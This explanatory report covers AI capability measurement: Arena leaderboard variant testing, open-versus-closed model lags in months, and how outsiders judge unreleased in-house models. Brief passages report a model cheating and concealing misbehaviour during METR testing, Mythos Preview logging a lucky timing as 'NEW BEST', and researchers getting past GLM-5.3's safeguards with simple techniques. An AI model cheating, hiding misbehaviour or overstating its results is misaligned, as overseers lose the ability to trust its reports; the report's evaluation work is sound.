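In a test on the real site, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so neither gap is good evidence of a difference in quality. But a developer that can publish only the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise.

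Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, whereas the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. More battles make a rating more precise and give the developer more examples of what Arena's users ask. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

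Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Cohere. Cohere competes with the companies they criticised, and it had complained to Arena that its model rarely appeared.

### Arena's reply and the new rules

Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and said even that gain would disappear as new votes came in. The table above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible and the 100-point figure looks much too high for luck alone. Arena also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so a gain there doesn't establish an equal gain in human votes.

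Arena and its critics also disagreed about open models' share of battles, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused its critics of counting only 8.8%. But Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with only open weights, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena denied having an unstated policy, pointing to rules for unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the old rules hadn't made this clear.

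In May 2025, LMArena (2025) changed its policy so that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The site also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models while officially listing 47 as retired. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model gets enough new votes.

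Fresh votes correct well for luck because they don't depend on which variant did well earlier, but a developer can still choose the variant that best suits Arena's voters over one that is better at other work. The critics had also asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit each developer to about three variants at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them.

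### Models that are not yet generally available

Arena normally lists only models that are generally available, so Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't qualify. Arena makes an exception for models that will open to the public within two weeks of their score's publication. The developer must announce this publicly and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and Arena's visitors must be able to chat with the model in the meantime. If the developer misses the deadline or releases a different model, Arena removes the score.

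Both of Google's recent flagships had scores before they went on general sale. Arena listed Gemini 4 Argon on the day Google announced it, and Carbon took first place a day after its announcement, according to 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*. Arena's two-week limit may be one reason Google's waits before general sale were so short and similar, though the dates alone can't establish that. If Arena followed its own rule, the public could also chat with both models on its site before Google's customers got them.

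Some people had used Argon even earlier without knowing it. 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026) reports that Google confirmed Argon was the model called "3.8 Flash" that appeared on Arena on 15 September, 15 days before the announcement. Anonymous testing like this lets outsiders briefly try an unreleased model, but they can't choose it or be sure what it is.

### What voters can and can't judge

Votes are good evidence of what people like in everyday conversation. Visitors keep bringing new prompts, so a model can't succeed by memorizing a fixed set of answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' account of the site, found that users' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The site had about 240,000 votes then, and the models were much weaker. Mistakes have probably become harder to spot since.

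Suppose only model A is correct on 10% of prompts and only model B on 4%, and votes split evenly on the rest because voters have no preference. If voters noticed every error, A would win 53% of votes and lead by 21 rating points. If they noticed one error in three, A would win 51% and lead by only 7 points, which B could easily make up with a more pleasant style. Someone who asks a tax question because they don't know the answer is unlikely to notice a wrong reply.

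Separate leaderboards help with some of this. On the web development leaderboard, voters can try the pages the models built, so they can see many of the faults. The Expert leaderboard uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, whose writers may know enough to check the answers. *DSArena* (2026) extends blind voting to whole data analyses and records voters' reasons and details of how each agent worked.

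Long agent tasks are harder to judge by comparing two answers. Since June 2026 Arena has ranked agents separately, using signs of success or trouble during real use, such as whether people download the files, complain or have to correct the agent. The order is quite different from the one for chat. 杨 reports that in late November Claude Fable 5.2 led the agent ranking, with Gemini 4 Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh.

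## How is a capability gap turned into months?

Testers turn a capability gap into months by working out how long ago the leading models were as capable as the trailing model is now. They usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't publish the weights. In 2026 the best open models were about two to ten months behind, depending on the tests and on the rule for deciding that one model had caught up with another. When testers say a model is months "ahead of trend", they are comparing it with a line through earlier scores, not with its rivals.

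### Points and months

The gap in points is the difference between two models' scores on one date. The time lag is how long ago the leading models first reached the trailing model's score. The scores in this example are invented:

| Date | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 140 | – | – | – |
| April | 142 | – | – | – |
| July | 144 | 140 | 4 points | 6 months |
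| October | 152 | 142 | 10 points | 6 months |
| Next January | 160 | 152 | 8 points | 3 months |

In July the best open model scores 140, which closed models had reached six months earlier. By the following January the best open model scores 152 and the gap has doubled to 8 points, but the lag has halved to three months, because closed models only reached 152 in October. Closed models gained 2 points a quarter at first and 8 points a quarter later, so each month of lag now represents more points. Zvi made the same observation in *On Kimi K3*, about an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. He wrote that it was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now".

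The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither model had changed.

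In the same data, the number of days per point varies. Kimi was 14 points above Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, and 84 days closer to the frontier. Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 368 points, was 31 points above Kimi, but that gap corresponded to only 93 days.

The lag has the advantage of depending only on the order of the scores. If a tester stretched the top of the scale, the gaps in points would grow but the lag would stay the same. This matters for the ECI, whose points may not be equal units. In October 2025, Epoch AI described an average gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In its data from May 2026, those two models were less than 3 points apart.

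### When has an open model caught up?

On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points since January, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter rule for deciding when an open model had caught up.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI value and looked back for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it recalculated the index many times on resampled scores and compared the two models within each recalculation. The open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations.

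This rule is generous, since an open model can count as having caught up with a model that scores higher in 95% of the recalculations. The stricter version requires the open model's main estimate to be higher than the other model's.

Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April, had an ECI value of 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind at release. Under the generous rule, it only had to beat Gemini 3 Pro in one recalculation out of 20. If it did so but did not meet the same test against GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, its lag would be just over four months.

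The generous rule shortens the lag when data are noisy. With fewer benchmark scores, the recalculations vary more, so fewer of the older leaders are significantly better than the open model, and the lag falls without any evidence that the open model is more capable. Six months is therefore the better estimate of how much earlier closed models reached the same level, and four months is closer to a lower limit.

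The strict rule has a different weakness. The frontier moves in jumps, so a small change in a model's score can change its lag by months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 2 points lower, it would have been below GPT-5, and its lag could have been up to three months longer. That is a small difference, given that the 90% interval for its score was almost 11 points wide. Averaging over five months, as Epoch AI did, smooths out some of these jumps.

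### Why the estimates differ

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published two estimates in 2026, one in CAISI (2026) and the other in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, measured the lag in cybersecurity, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
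|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | The best on each day since January | ECI | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
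| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | About 3 months |

For July, CAISI named two closed models similar in capability to GLM-5.2: GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The table gives the number of months from each model's release to GLM-5.2's.

DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of this disagreement comes from how many of the tests are private. On GPQA Diamond, a public test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

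A broader comparison of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, so the lag for each of those thresholds is 4.3 months.

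Contamination may make the lag measured on public benchmarks too short. But the lag measured on private benchmarks could also be too long, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Such faults probably don't explain the eight-month lag in the table, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled and reproduced the developer's GPQA score. For work unlike any public benchmark, the longer estimates are probably the better guide.

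The set of tests can also change between two estimates. The estimated lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but the July set no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had scored 46% and Opus 4.6 63%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 may still be the stronger model overall, but the two lags don't measure how much stronger.

Saturated tests hide a lag. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* therefore uses different tests for different periods. It measures Llama 2-70B, an open model from 2023, on tests that were still hard at the time, such as GSM8K.

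The lag also varies with the kind of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only similar to one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

Estimates for the same model can differ widely. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, while Zvi thought it was at least four months behind and probably about six. The main finding of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was that the model performed significantly below the latest frontier models, with no estimate in months.

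### Months ahead of trend

A model's distance from the trend is measured against a line through earlier frontier scores. Suppose the best score was 100 in January 2023, 112 in January 2025 and 136 in January 2026, and a new model scores 156 in April 2026. A line through the 2025 and 2026 scores rises by 2 points a month and predicts 142 for April. The new model is 14 points above the line, which would take another seven months to reach 156, so the model is seven months ahead of trend.

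In June 2026, Epoch AI converted capability gaps into months using a cybersecurity version of the ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. It fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

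If the frontier had kept to its earlier pace, it would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. This is not a forecast of when rivals would match the model, since they could also move ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and, by the central estimates, was about three and a half months of average progress below it. The intervals for the two models overlap, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

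Much of Mythos Preview's jump came from a few benchmarks, including ExploitBench and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's own test of attacks on blockchain programs. Most of the benchmarks measure building attacks, so seven months is not an estimate of progress in finding flaws. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some benchmarks. On ExploitGym, it treated 65% as a perfect score because the benchmark's makers thought only 60% to 70% of the flaws allowed a full attack. Any assumed maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

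The index leaves out one of Mythos Preview's most striking results, its three complete attacks on AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed, which is the measure the index uses. The model's score might have been higher if the test had been included.

### The choice of trend line

In the invented example, a line from January 2023 to January 2026 rises by only 1 point a month. It predicts 139 for April 2026, which puts the same model 17 months ahead of trend instead of 7. Because slow early years make a later jump look larger, CAISI starts its trend lines with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason before answering. CAISI also draws a band around each line to show which other straight lines would fit the data.

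The result also depends on which recent models the trend line includes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, above the "pre-Astra trend for reasoning models" that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) used for comparison in *The Epoch Brief*. A line that included GPT-6 Astra would probably be steeper and leave Fable 5.2 less far ahead. Leaving out the newest models makes sense for someone asking whether progress has sped up, but a forecaster who believes it has should include them.

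The pace of progress also affects conversions from task length to months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to put open models about 4.4 months behind. It assumed that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. The formula is:

lag = doubling time × log₂(closed horizon / open horizon)

A lag of 4.4 months corresponds to closed models having horizons 1.74 times as long as those of open models. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same ratio gives a lag of 2.9 months. The lag is shorter because closed models would have gained the same lead in less time, not because open models would be any better.

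Mozilla also estimated that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such extrapolation is risky. In a June 2026 blog post, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the related Progress Index.

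### Counting restricted models

Counting restricted models as part of the closed frontier can greatly change the gap in points without changing the lag. Suppose that, in the first table, a developer has had a restricted model with a score of 170 since December. The gap in the last row grows from 8 points to 18. The lag remains three months, because public closed models reached 152, the open model's score, in October. The lag changes only if a restricted model was the first to reach the open model's score. If one had scored 152 in August, the lag would be five months.

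Mythos Preview had the first kind of effect in July. CAISI reported that it captured 57% of the flags on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Counting Mythos Preview widened the gap from about 19 points to 36. But GLM-5.2's overall cybersecurity level matched that of Opus 4.6, which went on sale in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag was therefore about four months whether or not Mythos Preview was counted.

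Once open models approach the level of Mythos Preview, the choice of start date also affects the lag. An open model that matched it would be 63 days further behind if the lag were measured from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April instead of Fable 5's release on 9 June. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could, like Mythos Preview, build complete attacks by itself. Their comparison is about the kind of ability, so it doesn't establish that the two models were equal.

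For hacking, counting the months from Fable 5 would be misleading because of its filters. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for its capability tests. An open model can therefore be months behind the closed models in those tests and still give more help with an attack than the versions on sale, which have their safeguards on.

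All these estimates leave out models that companies use only in-house, which Epoch AI lists as a reason its four-month estimate may be too short. For released models, the gap also depends on whether it is counted from the end of training or from the release date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so counting from the release date makes an open model that later matched it look about seven months closer to what OpenAI had in-house than it was.

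## How can outsiders judge a model they cannot use?

Outsiders can usually find out some of what a hidden model can do, and sometimes roughly how far ahead it is of the same company's earlier models. They can rarely rank it against a rival's model. Their evidence comes from the developer's reports, testers the developer lets in, results anyone can check, and predictions based on other scores. Based on the published figures, Anthropic's Model 2 appears to be about a month ahead of Mythos 5 in general ability, and further ahead at Anthropic's own research work.

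### The tests behind "somewhat more capable"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. Two measures in it help to explain the company's phrase about Model 2. The Anthropic ECI (AECI) is a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. CoBench tests whether the model can find the root causes of problems from Anthropic's own work that the company has already solved.

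| Model | AECI | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |

新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) credits the AECI values to an internet user called prinz. Zvi gives the same 1.5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2, and equates it with about a month of progress. He thinks this is probably too low, because Anthropic may have built Model 2 for internal work without giving it the usual range of general skills.

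The CoBench gap is much bigger, but Anthropic left out the tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, which lowers that model's score compared with the others. Mythos 5 still scored lower than Mythos Preview, although its AECI score is more than 2 points higher. This could be chance, since the test would need about 950 tasks for a 4.5-point difference between two separate scores to pass the usual 95% threshold. It would need only about 120 for Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 to pass.

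According to Zvi, Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85% on CoBench. 新智元 describes 85% as the success rate of the company's human researchers. Both can be true if Anthropic took the human score as its threshold. Model 2 scores well below 85%, and Anthropic wrote that the model's improvement was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

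The report contains plenty that Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish. For example, it disclosed an eleven-month lapse that The Next Web covered under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such disclosures make it less likely that the company wrote the report as an advertisement, but they don't help outsiders check the scores, because nobody outside Anthropic can run CoBench on Model 2.

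Developers' reports also get weaker as models improve. Anthropic had less confidence in its August assessment of automated research than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It had the same problem with Mythos Preview in April and relied mainly on how the model did in daily work. In a survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that this number would fall if it talked with the respondents, and admitted that its overall judgement was hard to make clear to outsiders. It did publish examples of the model's failures, including a tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors after asking twice for a fact-check.

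### Anthropic's private version of the ECI

Anthropic introduced the AECI in the same document. It applies Epoch AI's method to data on about 300 models. Most of the data came from Epoch, and Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. These should help at the top of the scale, where public benchmarks are scarce. But most benchmarks in the full set were below Mythos Preview's level, so the model's score had a wide margin of error.

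An AECI value can't be compared with a public ECI value, even though the two scales use similar numbers. Few tests and few models link Anthropic's internal results to Epoch's data, so an error in one of those links can shift a whole group of scores. The two scales also use different benchmarks, and Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that the April version also assigned the scale's fixed value of 130 to the wrong model, because Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company corrected this in its next system card.

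The AECI is therefore useful mainly for comparing Anthropic's models with each other. Model 2's AECI of 162.79 doesn't show that the model is about equal to Claude Fable 5, which has a public ECI of 162.5, or behind GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 166.

Anthropic also used it to check whether its progress had sped up. It took the models that had set a new high score, chose one as a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The ratio of the two slopes measures the acceleration:

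| Breakpoint | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points | 28.8 points | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points | 67.4 points | 4.28 |

With the later breakpoint, the second line depends on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months apart. Over such a short period, the growth rate depends as much on the announcement date as on the score. If a new model scores 8 points above the last one and is announced two months later, growth is 48 points a year. If the company waits another two months to announce the same model, growth is 24. Both breakpoints show an acceleration, which is some evidence that one occurred, but there is far too little data to tell whether growth became "nearly twice as fast" or "over four times as fast".

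Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances its human researchers made without much help from AI. It called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

### Days of access, under a confidentiality agreement

OpenAI gave METR more access than customers get when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through the API, and could read the model's raw reasoning, which customers normally can't see. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answered a questionnaire about risks.

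In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential material, and reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could freely publish whatever depended only on information that was now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

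These terms probably did little harm here, since the post describes the model's cheating and its concealment of misbehaviour. The bigger worry is that if a company did block a damning conclusion, readers would see a milder post or none at all, and couldn't tell that anything had been blocked.

Time is another limit. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside testers had before various launches. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, with human spot checks and corrections, so individual entries may contain errors. These are the entries for METR and the UK's AISI that give a clear length of time:

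| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |

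The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of these evaluations. Every period in the table is shorter. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also got early access to Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

A rushed test gives better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. Before the launch of Mythos Preview, outside testers gave an early version an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution involved five key insights. The model found four of them, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find those four and make them work. They attributed the model's failure to find the fifth to lack of time and its poor judgement of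 its own ideas, so four out of five is a minimum. The result could also overstate the model's research ability, because this task gave quick and clear feedback, which most research doesn't.

Outsiders can also review a company's argument without testing the model. METR did this for part of Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR an internal review, some results of its monitoring for faster research, and details of its staff survey. METR had also read five passages that the company cut from the public version. Reviewers with this material can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, though they still depend on the company's choice of documents.

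Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request such reviews and approve the reviewer. When Zvi wrote about the August report, the trust had not requested a review of it. For now, the public relies mostly on Anthropic's own claims about what Model 2 can do.

### Proofs and other record results

A mathematical proof is unusual evidence about an unreleased model because outsiders can check it without using the model or trusting its developer. In the summer of 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those problems had known solutions, but by 2026 internal models were solving problems that nobody had solved before.

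In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used a research system running a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. On 4 December OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reported that the main result had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer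 check every step.

These results show that the models, with whatever software and help they had, can sometimes do mathematics at the level of the best human researchers. They don't show how often, because companies announce successes and seldom list the problems on which a model failed. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem and its developer tries it on 300. The chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. A better model with a 3% chance, tried on only 20 problems, has a 46% chance of solving at least one, so its developer is much less likely to have a success to announce.

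Picking the best result also inflates ordinary measurements. Anthropic described a session in which Mythos Preview, after speeding up a program, ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky 7.473 as "NEW BEST", though the code was no faster than before. Someone who saw only the best time would have credited the model with an extra 1.4% speedup.

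Even a developer can find it hard to tell how much its model contributed to a piece of research. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company looked into these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Checking a proof settles whether the result is true, but readers still need to know who chose the problem, how many attempts the model had and what they cost.

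### Predicting a score nobody has measured

A forecaster can estimate a hidden model's score on one scale from its score on another, using models that have both. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, written by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, did this in the spring. It uses AECI values read off Anthropic's chart and fits a straight line between them and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizons. The line explained over 99% of the variation among models METR had already measured.

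The line predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and horizons of 18.8 and 2.6 hours for the weaker Claude Opus 4.7.

METR's interval for an early version of Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, includes the forecast of 40.3 hours. But it also includes the 18.8 hours predicted for Opus 4.7, so it is too wide to test the forecast well. The author had warned of this problem, because the longest task in METR's collection takes a person 30 hours, and had recommended the 80% horizon as a better check.

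A simpler forecast extends the trend line from earlier models and needs no score from the new one. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7, a routine upgrade, scored about 1 point above the line, well within the usual error. Outsiders needed the forecast most for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic was holding it back, but that model scored 5.8 points above the line, a miss equal to about five months of progress.

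Converting AECI to time horizon would have avoided that mistake, but only because Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's AECI. If a developer's figure is wrong, a prediction based on it will be wrong too.

### What companies must disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that a company uses in-house. It requires companies to report on the risks of these models every three months, as Buck and Anders mention in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* The reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services and may not be made public. Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage severe risks, and must report serious incidents within 15 days.

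New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A framework covers a company's general procedures, and an incident report comes only after something has gone wrong, so an outsider who read both might still not learn that a particular model exists.

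Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the EU AI Office a safety report by the time they put one of their most capable models on the market. They may never have to send one for a model they keep in-house.

None of these rules requires a company to publish a hidden model's benchmark scores. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it regularly publishes risk reports. The company can rewrite that policy, and it had revised two of the policy's risk thresholds since its previous report. A competitor with an equally strong model and no such policy could have chosen not to disclose it.

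Careful wording can also exclude a hidden model from a comparison. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it said they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities "of any model we have released". That excludes the unreleased Model 2, so the claim doesn't show which of the company's models was best at hacking.

### How large is the hidden lead?

Acharya and Delaney argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies increasingly keep to themselves AI systems "considerably ahead" of anything the public can use. They wrote soon after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, when OpenAI's olympiad model was still months from release. They worry that the most capable models are attractive to thieves, and that policymakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers these models may pose.

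Buck and Anders make the gap sound much smaller. Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing everything semi-public about AI, including rumours, 2.5 months early. The median estimate among company staff Buck had asked was similar. This is an estimate of how much insiders know, including about safety methods and company culture, not of how much better their models are. It also comes from someone who already hears a lot of gossip.

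Buck and Anders think insiders now get little advance notice of new capabilities, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. By their count, though, OpenAI once kept o1 secret for ten months, even longer than GPT-4.

The dates for Mythos Preview fit a lead of a few months. Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026, 42 days before outsiders learned of the model's abilities and 105 days before the public could use Fable 5, a model of the same class. Model 2's AECI lead over Mythos 5 is shorter, at about a month.

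A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Zvi considers the two-month step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview worth several ordinary releases. Filters widen the gap in some fields. In August, the model a Fable 5 subscriber could use was perhaps a month behind what Anthropic's staff had in general ability, but much further behind in writing exploits. Acharya and Delaney are right about fields where companies hold models back, such as hacking, but for ordinary work the evidence favours the smaller estimate.

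Competition may not keep the gap small. Buck and Anders expect it to widen if one company pulls ahead because AI is speeding up its research, since that company would be under less pressure to release anything. Anthropic's pause on new public releases in November could also widen the gap, though its motive was different. Estimates of the gap also depend on models that companies eventually disclosed. For a model that nobody has mentioned, outsiders can only go by past delays, and o1's ten-month delay may not be the longest.

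## Which accessible model is the most capable on a given date?

On 5 December 2026, the most capable model that ordinary customers in the United States could use was probably Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, about 3 points more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a new test of professional work, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in Arena's blind votes. The steps below show how to reach this answer, and they work for other dates too.

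### Setting the date, country and user

The comparison needs an exact date because leads are usually short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. November 2026 was especially busy. On 8 November, ordinary customers couldn't yet use any of the four models that led the Intelligence Index by the end of the month.

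The user in this example is an adult in the United States with a paid API account and no special vetting. A person with only a free account could not use Fable 5.2 or Carbon. A vetted security team could also consider Claude Mythos 5.2. A company that must keep all its data on its own machines could consider only open-weight models.

### Removing models the user can't get

It helps to list every model that might plausibly lead, including those the public can't use, and then cross out the inaccessible ones, so that readers can see what the answer leaves out. Anthropic's Model 2 and the OpenAI model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture are crossed out because they are in-house models, and Mythos 5.2 is crossed out because only vetted organisations can use it. Any of these three might be more capable than every model left on the list.

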